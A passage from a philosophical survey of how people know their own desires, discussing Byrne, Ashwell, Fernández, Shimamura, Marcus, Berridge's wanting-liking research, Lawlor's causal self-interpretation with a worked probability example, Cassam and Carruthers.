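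Conlan and colleagues also object that nobody actually follows BEL, and they call this objection potentially "lethal" to the whole approach. People who follow a rule of the form "If this, do that" try to comply whenever the condition holds, or at least feel at fault when they don't. The star Proxima Centauri either has more than two planets or it doesn't, and BEL would require everyone to believe that they believe whichever is true. But people who have no opinion on the matter see nothing wrong with themselves. Conlan and colleagues say that some of Byrne's other rules have the same defect, and DES seems to have it too. It is desirable for Pam to walk to work tomorrow, but she is not at fault for failing to believe that she wants to.

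One might amend the rule to apply only when a person has *concluded* that an option is desirable. The reviewers reply that she would then have to know her own conclusion, which is knowledge of her own mind, so the rule would no longer be purely outward-looking.

This objection seems weaker than the one about the easy question. To follow a rule in Byrne's sense, a person must recognise that its condition holds, but she need not know that she has recognised it. Someone who takes an umbrella because she sees that it is raining need not also notice that she sees it. By the reviewers' test, nobody would follow the rule about grey clouds either, since there are always grey clouds somewhere that one knows nothing about. At most, the reviewers have shown that "rule" is a misleading word for a habit of reasoning.

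Byrne has since replied to some critics of the book, but *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (Byrne 2026) takes up the commentaries of those four philosophers, not those of Conlan, Merlo or Wright.

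## Do people know a desire by how attractive its object seems?

The man on the sofa in Byrne's example thinks a bike ride would be good, but the idea doesn't appeal to him. Ashwell suggests that people learn what they want from how valuable a thing *appears* to them, whatever they believe about its value.

She compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in fins that point inwards on one line and outwards on the other, making one line look longer. A person who has measured the lines knows that they are equal, but they still look unequal. People can also believe that something is there without seeing it, as when they hear that there is a tree behind a fence.

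Flossing is like the hidden tree. Ashwell believes her dentist that flossing is desirable, but it doesn't look desirable to her and she doesn't want to do it. Another glass of wine is like the lines. She has good evidence that drinking it would be a bad idea, but it still looks attractive, so she knows she wants it. A person may also still believe that an old hobby is worthwhile after it has stopped appealing to her, much as she would still believe a tree was there after shutting her eyes.

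This account handles the sofa case more simply than Byrne's three conditions do. Cycling doesn't appeal to the man, so he doesn't think he wants to cycle. He will think he wants to stay on the sofa if and only if it appeals to him. He never has to consult his intentions. The account also works for the person who judges parenthood valuable but has no desire for it.

Standing desires are harder for this account to explain. After a huge lunch, a diner may find no food attractive but still know that she wants to try the new restaurant on Friday. She could imagine being hungry again, but then she would be relying on how attractive the food *would* seem, not on how it seems now.

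### What value appearances cost

Ashwell admits that her proposal makes large assumptions. People would need a faculty for seeing value in things, or at least for seeming to see it. Desires would probably also have to cause these appearances, so that wanting a thing makes it look attractive. Otherwise the appearances would be no guide to what people want. But a special connection of this sort is much of what philosophers hoped to avoid by explaining self-knowledge in terms of looking outward. Ashwell suggests that desires may be partly a means of finding out what is valuable. The connection would then help explain how people do that, and nobody would have to posit it just to explain self-knowledge. She adds that anyone who can't accept value appearances should stop claiming that people know their desires by looking outward.

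She had been more pessimistic in an earlier conference paper, *Knowing Our Desires*. On the view it considers, a chocolate cake looks tasty in the same way as it looks brown. If so, small children should assume that everybody wants what they want, since the attraction would seem to belong to the cake. But at about two and a half, children talk about different people wanting different things, and they contrast their own beliefs with other people's only after they are three. This counts against the view, though perhaps not heavily, because a toddler whose brother keeps refusing the cake has plenty of evidence that he doesn't want it, however delicious it looks to her.

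It is also unclear whether someone who consults an appearance is still looking outward. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, objects that "Does this appear desirable to me?" is a question about one's own mind, so Ashwell has replaced one question about one's own mind with another. A defender could reply that the drinker attends to the wine and not to herself, but the comparison with the lines counts against this. Someone who has measured the lines and attends only to them will say that they are equal. To say that they *look* unequal, she has to consider her own experience. Similarly, a drinker who thinks the wine would be a mistake has to consider her own experience to say that it appears desirable.

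Shimamura also doubts that everything people want looks good to them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which a man's day has gone so badly that he feels he might as well finish it by ruining the little he has achieved. Shimamura thinks the man wants to do this precisely because it seems harmful and worthless. The account explains very little if "appears valuable" means only that the man feels drawn to the act, which is a problem for anyone who replies that ruining his work must hold some bitter appeal for him.

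### Knowing a desire by what caused it

Jordi Fernández gives feelings and judgements of value a different role. Fernández (2007), in *Desire and Self-Knowledge*, proposes that people form beliefs about their desires on the basis of their grounds for those desires. By a ground he means a state that normally causes the desire. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transparent Minds*, a review of the book in which he developed the idea, he calls this the "bypass" model, because a person goes round the desire and looks for its usual cause. There are three such causes:

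- Someone may want one thing as a means to another. She wants to get to the airport and believes that the bus goes there, so she wants to take the bus.
- She may value something. If she values studying philosophy, she will normally want to study it.
- She may have an urge, which Fernández defines as an experience of *not* having or doing something as unpleasant. Thirst is the obvious example.

In each case, the same state produces both the desire and the belief that she has it. Her thirst makes her want a drink, and it also makes her believe that she wants one. Such beliefs will usually be true, since things with a common cause tend to occur together. Nobody else can form beliefs about her desires from her thirst in this way. Fernández can also explain cravings without assuming that people approve of them. A smoker who is trying to give up learns of his desire from an urge, whatever he thinks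 of cigarettes. But the account has the same problem with flossing as Byrne's, because someone who values flossing has a ground for believing that she wants to floss even if she doesn't want to.

Fernández says that, on his account, we learn what we want by looking outward. When asked whether he wants a drink, he writes, he considers having one, and specifically whether he feels like having one. Marcus replies that whether one feels like having a drink is as much a question about one's mind as whether one wants it. Cortés Bau (2024), in *Transparent Desires and the Uniformity of Self-Knowledge*, extends this objection to the other two grounds, arguing that the traveller has to know that she wants to get to the airport, and that valuing philosophy is something a person does, not a feature of philosophy.

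Fernández's partial answer is that people need only have the experience, without first forming a belief about it. They would then not have to answer a question about their own minds, but they would have no question about the world to answer either. The account would then describe an inner mechanism that turns urges into beliefs, which Ashwell thinks is roughly what Fernández has ended up with.

A further difficulty is that an urge seems either too vague to identify the desire or too similar to it to explain how one knows about it. Cortés Bau imagines someone who feels anxious at a party. He can't tell from the discomfort alone that he wants to leave, since it would fit equally well with wanting to lock himself in the bathroom, or to get onto the dance floor in the hope that the feeling passes. Marcus similarly finds it preposterous that anyone could tell from bare sensations that she wants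 apple juice and not pear juice. Fernández could say that an urge is more than a sensation, because it is displeasure at not having apple juice in particular. But that sounds like a desire for apple juice. Andreotta (2020) likewise argues in *Extending the Transparency Method beyond Belief* that "I feel like a drink" just describes the desire in other words.

A desire may also cause the feeling that accompanies it. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone hooked on a television series finds it unpleasant not to be watching it, most likely because she wants to watch it and can't. Her displeasure would then be an effect of her desire. The reviewer suggests that Fernández should let people learn of a desire from its effects as well as its causes. This would improve the account, but it would also bring it close to Ashwell's, on which a thing looks attractive because the person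 wants it.

### Thinking the thought that the desire consists in

Shimamura believes that all these attempts to copy Evans's method share a flaw. Someone who sincerely answers that it is hot outside uses the same ability that she uses in believing that it is hot, which is why she can go on to say that she believes it. But judging that a cinema trip would be desirable, or noticing that it looks desirable, is not the same as wanting to go. Shimamura therefore requires a method for knowing one's desires to *redeploy* the ability to desire, which means that a person should answer the outward question by actually wanting the thing.

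To find such a question, he starts from a theory of what desire is. He uses the word broadly, for anything that moves people to act, including intentions, hopes and wishes. A person who wants something in this sense will tend to bring it about unless she wants something incompatible more strongly or believes it can't be done. He then asks how the thing wanted looks from her point of view, and arrives at three questions:

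- For something she is set on doing: "Will I do it, whether or not there is evidence that I will?"
- For something that other aims may crowd out: "Other things being equal, would I do it?"
- For something outside her power: "If I were in a position to choose, would I choose it?"

The proviso about evidence excludes mere predictions, such as a marathon runner's knowledge that she will wear down her sneakers, which is Byrne's example. Shimamura applies it to the other two questions as well. The second question covers a night when he wants to go to the cinema but has too much work, and the third covers his hope that a friend in a town hit by a hurricane is safe.

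These questions avoid several earlier problems. Someone who craves another slice of cheesecake but expects it to make her sick can answer that she would eat it, other things being equal, even if she doesn't find it desirable on the whole. The man on the sofa can answer that he wouldn't go cycling, even though nothing is stopping him.

A tired student may say, "I will study, though I do not want to." Shimamura replies that the student does want to study in his broad sense, since something is moving him to do it. That is fair, but it means the method finds desires in the broad sense and can't distinguish them from the narrower kind the student says he lacks. It therefore offers little help to a diner wondering what she would enjoy. Shimamura allows that desires in the narrower sense may involve a feeling of pleasure that people can't discover by asking an outward question, and that we may need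 a second account to explain this feeling.

The questions about what one *would* do raise a more serious worry. Shimamura describes a man who sincerely tells his friend Ken's wife over the phone that he would do anything to help with Ken's painful but not fatal illness, which a million-dollar operation would cure. Just after hanging up, the man learns that he has won a million dollars in the lottery, and he finds that he has more important uses for the money. Shimamura accepts that people make such mistakes. He takes his theory to predict that they will be wrong about what they want more often when the question is harder to answer, which researchers could test. But the example seems to show that a person can sincerely answer "I would" without having a desire as strong as he claims. If so, giving the answer isn't the same as having the desire, and the method fails Shimamura's own requirement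 in the cases where people most need help.

### Desire as pleasure in the prospect

Andreotta appeals to pleasure instead, proposing that "Do I want to go to the karaoke bar?" amounts to asking "Would going there bring me pleasure or satisfaction?" He thinks it would be absurd for someone to say that going would please her but that she has no desire to go. Cortés Bau disagrees, and imagines a regular swimmer at the end of a rough week. The swimmer knows that a swim would be pleasant, because it nearly always is, but she is tired and sad and only wants to stay at home and watch films, which is not absurd. The example is like the earlier one about the sofa, but with a judgement about pleasure in place of a judgement about desirability.

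Marcus avoids the problem by distinguishing between *judging* that something would be pleasant and *taking pleasure* in the thought of it. The swimmer does the first but not the second. Following Aristotle, he holds that a pleasure-linked desire just is the pleasurable imagining of its object, which he describes as a "shadow" of the pleasure one would feel in the real thing. Somebody enjoying her dinner doesn't have to work out what she is enjoying, because her pleasure presents the food as delicious and keeps her eating. When she looks forward to the dinner, she imagines the food instead of eating it, but the rest is the same. Her pleasure already has an object, so she knows what she wants in wanting it. Marcus thinks this is how someone who wakes in the night craving ice cream differs from someone who has concluded from evidence that ice cream would do her good.

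Marcus's view assumes less than Ashwell's in one respect. Ashwell holds that a desire causes its object to appear attractive, and that the person learns of the desire from this appearance. Marcus holds that the desire and the appearance are the same thing, so he needs no causal link between them. He also doesn't claim that people know this kind of desire by looking outward, since he thinks that approach is hopeless here.

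Marcus adds a condition that makes the account much more surprising. To know what one wants, one must be drawn to something by the prospect of pleasure, and it must also give the pleasure one anticipated. In his example, a man pursues marriage with a film star and only later realises that he had wanted to marry the girl next door. Marcus compares the man to a Venus flytrap, which will close on a finger although what it "wants" is insects.

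In another of Marcus's examples, someone longs for an affair with a famous actor, has the affair, and is miserable. Afterwards she might say, "I thought I wanted it, but I didn't," or "I wanted it, and it was a mistake." Marcus allows both but thinks the first describes the situation better. He calls the sense of "desire" in the first remark objective, because it depends on what would really have pleased her. The second remark uses a subjective sense, which depends only on what drew her. He considers the objective sense more basic, just as one has to understand seeing before one can understand misperceiving.

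Marcus's main argument is that "Do I want this?" is a real question that a person can get wrong. A man wondering whether he wants a strong drink is trying to gauge his response to the prospect, and settling on an answer doesn't make it right. Even on the way to the bar, he can't be certain he is right. This is true, but it doesn't show that enjoying the drink would make him right. He might have mistaken general gloom for a desire to drink, a possibility Marcus mentions, and then he would have been wrong about his desire even before he took a sip.

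The husband knew that he wanted to marry the film star but was wrong about how he would feel once he had. It is hard to deny that he wanted to marry her, because that desire explains why he courted her and why he was pleased when she accepted. If he really wanted the girl next door all along, that desire had no effect at the time, and he had no pleasant daydreams about her that it could have consisted in. Marcus could reply that the husband wanted a happy marriage and mistook the film star for someone who could give him one, but that is most naturally understood as a mistake about how to get what he wanted.

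Marcus's condition works better for the diner with the menu. When she says she doesn't know what she wants, she already knows that all the dishes attract her. She is trying to work out which one will satisfy her, and only eating can settle that. His account also explains a difference between desire and belief. It would take a very strange story to explain how someone could believe that his own eyes were hazel and yet sincerely deny believing it. But it is not strange for someone to set out to be a philosopher and discover that poetry would have suited her better. People often misjudge what they will enjoy. One can accept all this without agreeing that everyone who is disappointed was ignorant of a desire.

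### Wanting without liking

Ashwell and Marcus tie desire to how appealing its object seems. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that different brain mechanisms produce the pull towards a reward and the pleasure of having it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he calls these "wanting" and "liking". He uses quotation marks because either can occur without a conscious feeling, and because "wanting" differs from pursuing a goal that one has thought about. "Wanting" depends on dopamine and comes in bursts when something brings the reward to mind.

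"Liking" depends on a few small patches of brain tissue, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. When researchers inject opioids into one of these patches, the rat's pleasure reactions to a sweet taste double or triple. If they inject the same drugs nearby, the rat "wants" more food but doesn't "like" it any better. Dopamine, too, mainly affects "wanting". *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, but that manipulating dopamine doesn't reliably change how much rats enjoy them.

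Something similar happens in people. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, another review, reports that when researchers blocked people's dopamine with drugs or lowered it through diet, participants' ratings of how much they liked food, cocaine or heroin stayed the same, but they reported wanting less of it.

Ashwell anticipated the difficulty in her conference paper. How good a thing seems fits better with liking it than with feeling moved to get it, and she thought that people who liked a thing without feeling moved to get it would probably know that they lacked the motivation. The ratings support her, since people whose wanting fell could report this while their liking stayed the same. But she could reply by drawing on Berridge, who writes that "wanting" makes the reminders of a reward attractive and hard to ignore, like magnets. If this pull is what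 she means by a value appearance, then appearances do follow wanting. The drinker would know her desire from the way the wine holds her attention, even if she no longer expected to enjoy it much. Ashwell worried, however, that a person can notice a pull of this kind only by attending partly to herself.

Addiction raises another problem for Marcus. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) hold that drugs can make some people's dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so that they "want" a drug more and more without liking it more. Suppose an addict in this state knows that the next dose will give him hardly any pleasure. He seems to know very well what he wants, and unlike the husband, he won't be surprised by the disappointment. Yet Marcus's condition implies that he either doesn't know what he wants or doesn't really want the drug.

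A defender of Marcus could reply that Berridge measures the pleasure of having a thing, whereas Marcus identifies desire with the pleasure of imagining it. The addict may still enjoy the thought of the drug. Some of Berridge's evidence supports this reply. Vivid imagery can set off "wanting" in people much as the sight of a reward does in animals, and in Walter Mischel's experiments, some children resisted a marshmallow by imagining salty pretzels. But imagery that sets off a desire need not be pleasant, and many cravings seem to consist mostly of discomfort, like the urges Fernández describes. The reply also defends only part of Marcus's view, since even if the addict has a desire and knows it from the inside, its object does not give the pleasure that Marcus requires.

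One might instead deny that Berridge's "wanting" is desire. Some cocaine addicts will work for doses too weak for them to feel, and choose them over salt water, but it isn't obvious that they want those doses in any sense they could report. Other cases are harder to dismiss. When doctors in Germany first switched on an electrode in one man's brain, he remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral, and planned to go. He went the next day. He plainly wanted to see the cathedral and knew it at once, though nobody recorded whether he also enjoyed the thought of it.

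The most promising answer is that such splits are abnormal. The review that describes the human ratings treats the splits as departures from the brain's normal working, often caused by drugs, other interference or addiction. In ordinary life, a person who wants her dinner probably enjoys the thought of it and then enjoys the dinner, so her pleasure in the prospect is a good guide to whether she wants it and whether she will enjoy it. This answer defends a claim about how people usually know what they want, but not the claim that a desire *is* a pleasurable imagining, which would rule out any such desire without the pleasure, even in a laboratory. Marcus could say that the laboratory cases involve some other kind of desire, but he would then have to explain how people know about that kind.

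It is also unclear which pleasure should count. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that "liking" gives an animal a quick estimate of a thing's long-run worth, and that later experience can cancel this estimate. If so, even a delicious first mouthful doesn't settle whether the diner chose well, and on Marcus's view she might have to wait to learn whether she had known what she wanted.

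## Do people infer their desires from evidence about themselves?

In Lawlor's example, Katherine imagines having a second child and enjoys the thought, but she still doesn't know whether she wants one. This suggests that wanting something isn't simply enjoying the thought of it. In Lawlor's view, Katherine has to treat her enjoyment as one clue among several and ask what is causing it.

### Katherine's search

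After the words "have another" startle her, Katherine starts noticing things she might otherwise have let pass. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She does not call up any of this deliberately. Lawlor calls such sensations, images and scraps of inner speech "internal promptings".

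Sometimes promptings like these are enough. Katherine says "I want another child", feels settled, and stops wondering. But she has been wistful about her son growing up for months, so one more wistful afternoon probably won't decide anything. She is more likely to say "I think I want another" and see how she reacts. If her reaction is "No, that's not it", she goes back to the same thoughts and images. She could also give up and say it is too hard to know. Lawlor doubts that this would last, because if Katherine never has a second child, she will feel some pressure to explain why, perhaps by saying she wanted one but not enough.

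If she keeps searching, she begins to imagine scenes deliberately instead of waiting for them to come to mind. She asks herself why she keeps thinking about this. She imagines the baby's cries and getting up at night to feed it, finds that she likes dwelling even on that, and later in the day recalls having liked it. When she replays a scene, she may also notice something she missed earlier, that the child she imagines is always just like the son she has, and then find herself fantasising about freezing him in time. In that case, she may really want to have him "all over again", which a second child would not give her.

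She can also test the desire by acting as though she has it. After provisionally saying that she wants another child, she might keep the baby clothes for now instead of giving them to charity. If all goes well, she no longer hears the voice that startled her, the pangs stop, and she starts to wonder how the family would manage with two children. Otherwise, her doubts return and she has to look again at what she wants.

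### Working back to a cause

Lawlor calls this process causal self-interpretation. Katherine asks what makes her keep returning to these scenes, and answers that it is a desire for another child. She isn't asking whether it would be reasonable to want one. Her answer depends on interpreting several things together. Her feeling about the acquaintance's pregnancy supports the conclusion only if it was envy, so if she comes to doubt that it was, she will have less reason to think she wants another child.

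Lawlor offers what she calls a speculative explanation of why desires produce images. People have many needs and attitudes but limited attention, so a desire is more likely to affect what someone does if it causes vivid images that hold her attention. But fears compete for attention too, and a woman who dreaded having another baby might also picture newborns again and again. Katherine therefore can't learn much just from how often she has the images. She also has to consider how she feels about them.

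Lawlor gives two characteristic signs that a person has identified a desire. The desire explains the images she has been having, and ascribing it to herself changes the images that follow, as when Katherine's wistfulness gives way to anticipation. Lawlor accepts that Katherine cannot be certain she is right. A different desire might explain the images equally well, and the change in her imaginings might come from relief at having an answer. Lawlor observes that some people find it so uncomfortable not to know what they want that they cling to the first answer they think of and try to live by it. Such a person might happily begin planning a nursery after reaching the wrong conclusion.

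A small calculation shows how evidence of this kind can add up. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose Katherine starts by thinking it equally likely that she does and doesn't want another child, which gives odds of 1 to 1. She is twice as likely to linger over the memory of a newborn if she wants another child as she is if she doesn't, and three times as likely to feel envy at the news of a pregnancy. Suppose also that the two promptings are independent, so that once it is settled whether she wants a child, having one prompting makes the other no more or less likely. She can then multiply:

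> Odds that she wants another child = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1
>
> Probability = 6 / (6 + 1) = 6/7, or about 86 per cent

Two fairly weak clues together make a good case. But if both came from the same tired, sentimental mood, multiplying them would count much of the evidence twice, and 6/7 would be too high.

Now add the possibility that Katherine doesn't want a second child but wants her son's infancy back. That would make the lingering and the envy just as likely as wanting a second child would. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that she wants another child, wants her son's infancy back, or wants neither. After the two promptings, the odds are:

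> Another child : her son's infancy : neither = 6 : 6 : 1

The probability that she wants another child has risen from one third to 6/13, or about 46 per cent, because the promptings count against her wanting neither another child nor her son's infancy back. But the two desires are equally likely to produce these promptings, so even a hundred more would bring the probability closer to one half but never past it. To tell the desires apart, she needs evidence that one is more likely to produce than the other, such as her reaction to imagining a daughter with a completely different temperament. This is why it matters if she notices that the child she imagines is always her son.

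Tooming and Miyazono (2023), in *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge*, argue that Katherine's question is hard because good evidence is difficult to get. She can develop an imagined scene in many directions, and the feelings it produces may indicate some other attitude. She may also confuse evidence about what she wants with evidence about what having two children would be like.

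Tooming and Miyazono then imagine that Katherine has a daughter, feels none of the contentment she expected, and catches herself mumbling "That's not what I wanted." Marcus, who holds that getting what we desire must give us the pleasure we anticipated, would agree that she hadn't wanted a second child. They conclude only that she was wrong to think she *valued* having another child, since valuing something involves being disposed to have the right feelings about it. Their conclusion seems more plausible because it allows that she did want a second child, which would explain her months of longing.

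### Cassam: inference in the easy cases too

Lawlor claims only that inference is one routine way people learn what they want, and she makes an exception for the simplest desires. In *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, a draft chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), Quassim Cassam argues that inference is the main source of people's knowledge of their standing beliefs, desires and hopes, including the simple ones.

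Cassam also allows evidence besides Lawlor's promptings, including people's dreams, judgements and behaviour. In a famous experiment, for example, students who had praised a dull task for very little money apparently inferred that they must have enjoyed it. Cassam even counts reasoning from what one *ought* to want as inference from evidence, because it relies on the assumption that one actually wants what one ought to want. This broad inferentialism includes methods that other philosophers present as alternatives to it. That makes it harder to refute, but it also means that we learn little about how someone got a piece of self-knowledge from hearing it called inferential.

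In *What Do You Really Want?*, an article for general readers in The Philosophers' Magazine, Cassam applies the idea to a man ordering a gin and tonic. When a companion asks how he knows that he wants one, he says that he just knows. Cassam suggests that the man may have pictured the drink, imagined its taste, or remembered enjoying one the night before, and then inferred from his reaction that he wanted one, so quickly that he barely noticed. On this view, his case differs from Katherine's only in degree.

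Cassam thinks this also explains how people can be wrong about simple desires. In another of his examples, a diner orders champagne and realises as he says the words that he really wants a vodka martini. Cassam admits that the diner might instead have changed his mind, so the example doesn't show that he was wrong about an existing desire. It does show how saying "I want this" can produce new evidence.

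If Cassam is right, people's access to their own desires is less special than most philosophers have supposed, because they have a special way of getting the evidence but no special way of inferring the desire from it. Only Katherine can feel her pangs, but she can tell her friend Melissa about them, and Melissa can then draw the same inference.

Cassam also disagrees with Lawlor about how Katherine knows her promptings. Lawlor describes her as noticing them. In *Knowing Your Evidence*, the next chapter of the draft, Cassam doubts that a yearning for another child has a distinctive feel that she could simply notice. He thinks she has to interpret the feeling, partly by drawing on her knowledge that the subject has been on her mind. Similarly, if she says to herself "I want another one" while folding her son's clothes, only the context makes it obvious what she wants another of.

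This seems to threaten a regress. If Katherine infers her desire from her promptings, and identifies her promptings using other facts about her mind, she must have learned those facts somehow too. Cassam compares the task to solving a complex simultaneous equation, in which each part helps to settle the others. He thinks the circularity is harmless as long as Katherine doesn't already have to know the desire she is trying to infer.

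That is a reasonable condition, but his example only just meets it. Most of the difficulty is in identifying the feeling as a yearning for another child. Once Katherine has done that, she has almost nothing left to work out, except perhaps whether the yearning reflects a lasting desire. Lawlor's examples of a memory that Katherine lingers over and a feeling that *could* be envy are more helpful because neither already contains the answer.

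Cassam extends the account beyond desire. In *Knowing Yourself*, another draft chapter, a man named Woody feels dismay and irritation when he imagines his teenagers' bedrooms. He infers from feelings like these that he cares about tidiness, and from this and similar concerns that he is fastidious.

### Carruthers: reading oneself as one reads others

People can work out what others think and want, an ability psychologists call mindreading. In *How we know our own minds*, Peter Carruthers (2009) argued that people know their own attitudes by turning this ability on themselves. He later developed this idea into what he calls the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory, which he summarises in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011).

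On Carruthers's theory, a single mental faculty interprets both other people and oneself, using only sensory material. When Katherine interprets a friend, this material includes what the friend says and does. When she interprets herself, it includes her own words and actions, as well as her inner speech and mental images. The faculty never has direct access to a desire. It infers what Katherine wants from the words "have another", the image of a newborn, and the sight of herself putting the baby clothes back in the cupboard. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *The Opacity of Mind*, the book in which Carruthers defends the theory, describes him as Ryle's heir.

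Lawlor and Carruthers agree that Katherine interprets inner speech and images. But Carruthers gives her outward behaviour and circumstances a larger part, and he thinks interpretation is the only access people have to their attitudes, including the desires Lawlor calls simple. Unlike Cassam, who discusses standing attitudes, Carruthers concentrates on current mental events such as judging and deciding, and he concludes that hardly any kinds of attitude are ever conscious.

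Carruthers's chief evidence is that people often confabulate, sincerely crediting themselves with thoughts they almost certainly never had. They also make the same kinds of mistake about themselves as about others. Philosophers such as Nichols and Stich accept that people sometimes interpret themselves, but think they have direct access to their own thoughts at other times. Carruthers replies that nobody has given a principled account of when each happens. He also argues that people confabulate about everyday thoughts when they should have been paying attention, so direct access should have worked in those cases if it ever works.

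A commentator on Carruthers's summary objected that self-knowledge is no more secure than knowledge of others only if people are wrong about themselves as often as they are about others. This seems right, since people could make many errors about their own minds and still judge them much better than they judge anyone else's.

The same commentator asked how inner speech could be evidence of belief unless a person already had some other way of checking that it matched her beliefs. The same question arises for desire. Perhaps Jim can learn from the words "I want tea" that he wants tea only if he has reason to think that such words usually match his desires. But he could have checked this without direct access to his desires, because when those words have gone through his head in the past, he has usually made tea and enjoyed it. He may also be entitled to rely on the connection without having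 checked it, as people rely on their eyesight.

### Why it doesn't feel like inference

The most common objection to all three accounts is that people usually seem to know what they want without inferring it. Paul Boghossian, whom Lawlor quotes, writes that in one's own case inference is "neither required, nor relevant."

Lawlor accepts that people often seem to know what they want without inference, but thinks this appearance can mislead. If someone asks a woman how she knows she wants to go for a run, she may say "I just do!" even though she inferred it from a restless feeling and an image of a path. Lawlor suggests that once she has ascribed the desire to herself, the restlessness and the image seem so much a part of it that she no longer thinks of them as separate clues. Nor is it an objection that the inference sounds laborious when spelled out, since a full account of how someone crosses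 a room full of furniture would sound laborious too.

Carruthers has a different explanation of why people don't notice that they are interpreting themselves. He thinks the mindreading faculty relies on a shortcut, the assumption that anyone who thinks she is, or is not, in a certain mental state is right. When someone else's remark is ambiguous, or when misunderstanding it would have serious consequences, people stop to consider what the speaker meant. They almost never do this with their own inner speech, because the shortcut leaves no room for a mistake.

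*How do we know our own desires*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more personal description. The writer sometimes feels a desire without knowing what it is for, and guesses by asking whether company or a drink of water would be appealing. At other times the answer seems to come at once, and the writer wonders whether this is direct knowledge or the same guessing done with more insight.

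These explanations show only that people could be making inferences without noticing. Cassam's main argument that they do is that knowledge of one's attitudes must rest on inference, inner observation, or nothing, and that there are decisive objections to the last two. But philosophers who think that knowing a desire is part of having it can accept that such knowledge rests on nothing further and deny that this is a problem.

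Cassam also argues that many supposed examples of immediate self-knowledge aren't self-knowledge, because "I'd like something cool to drink" is mainly a way of ordering a drink. This is a good point about what people say to waiters, but it doesn't apply to someone who silently notices that she is thirsty and wants some water. Lawlor's more modest position seems easier to defend. It requires only that people are sometimes aware of having to work out what they want. She argues against Shoemaker that a reasonable person would often have to do this even if someone simply offered her the thing she might want.

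### Knowledge or a lucky guess?

Even if Katherine's conclusion is true, it may not be knowledge if she could too easily have been wrong. Many philosophers hold that knowledge has to be "safe" in this sense. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but not a safe one, because if she had looked a few minutes later, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

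Katherine gathers her evidence over weeks or months, and her desire may change in that time. A pang of longing in March is evidence of what she wanted in March. If she draws her conclusion in May, the desire could easily have faded without her noticing, and she would still have reached the same conclusion. Byrne's method has a related weakness, because new evidence may change a person's judgement of how desirable something is without changing their desire for it.

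One solution is to recognise that Katherine is doing more than collecting evidence. As she searches, she also thinks about having a second child and imagines the details, and vividly imagining something one wants can strengthen the desire for it. Returning to these scenes helps to sustain her desire, so it is less likely to have faded by the time she reaches her conclusion. Her belief is then safer than it would be if she had only observed herself.

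This helps if her desire might fade, but not if she misidentified it from the start. If she really wants her son's infancy back, imagining newborns may strengthen that desire, and in May she will still be wrong about what she wants.

Imagination might also create a desire instead of sustaining one. Lawlor mentions Bernard Williams's claim that imaginative reflection can give a person new motivations or remove existing ones. After picturing a second child every evening for two months, Katherine might want one partly because she had pictured it so often. Her conclusion that she wants one would be true, but she would not have discovered what she wanted when she began. Lawlor describes the desire as existing independently of the search, but the more imagination contributes to making Katherine's belief safe, the less well this description fits.

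The objection is weak for stable desires, which could not easily have changed in the meantime. But people seldom have to search for those desires.

### Issa and the ice cream

Marcus accepts that people sometimes discover what they want in the way Katherine does. He denies that this gives them the kind of knowledge they need in order to act from a desire. He makes the point with three versions of a story about a woman called Issa:

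- Issa is hungry but doesn't know what she wants to eat. Her roommate Rudy says "Ice cream!", because she is always happy when she chooses it and always regrets choosing anything else. On the strength of this evidence, she picks up the scooper and goes to the freezer.
- Issa is listless. Her past experience supports the hypothesis that ice cream might jolt her out of this mood, so she ambles towards the freezer.
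- Issa wakes in the middle of the night dying for a bowl of ice cream. After some tossing and turning, she marches to the freezer.

Marcus thinks only the Issa who wakes in the night acts from a desire for ice cream. The listless Issa, after talking to Rudy, might say she is opening the freezer because she wants ice cream. But if she added "or that's what Rudy thinks, anyway", it would be clear that she was only taking his advice. She might even need willpower, since the thought of ice cream doesn't move her. She wants to stop feeling miserable, and a pill that achieved this would give her what she wanted. If she craved ice cream, a pill that suppressed her appetite would remove the craving without satisfying it.

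Marcus draws a parallel with repressed beliefs. A man who can't face the fact that his sister has cut off contact with him flies into a rage when his cousin suggests that the two are no longer close. From his rage, he may infer that he believes what his cousin said. He can then take account of having this belief, just as his cousin can. But as long as he is repressing it, he can't act on the fact that he and his sister are no longer close. Marcus thinks that a person can similarly know about a desire while remaining outside it. Inference may help her get back inside, but he compares it to a ladder she no longer needs once she has climbed it.

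The examples of Rudy's advice and the listless mood are less damaging to Lawlor than they appear. Rudy's evidence shows that ice cream will please Issa, and her past experience shows that it may cheer her up, but neither shows that she wants it now. Marcus holds that a desire of this kind is pleasure in the thought of something, and he says that in these cases Issa takes no pleasure in the thought of eating ice cream. If he is right, she doesn't have the desire, which explains why she can't act from it.

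A fairer test would be someone who already has a desire and learns of it by inference. Sinclair, the smoker in Roche's example, might infer from his repeated glances at his colleague's purse that he wants a cigarette. He is already drawn to the cigarettes, so once he realises this, he seems to have everything he needs to act from the desire.

Lawlor can also agree that accepting a hypothesis about oneself isn't enough. When Katherine's conclusion sticks, she begins to feel hope and make plans, which is much of what Marcus means by being inside a desire. But Marcus is right that she doesn't then have to infer each day that she wants a child. Cassam suggests that she remembers her earlier conclusion and, unless she has evidence to the contrary, assumes her desire hasn't changed. That may explain how she answers a friend who asks a few days later, but it hardly describes someone looking forward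 to having a baby.

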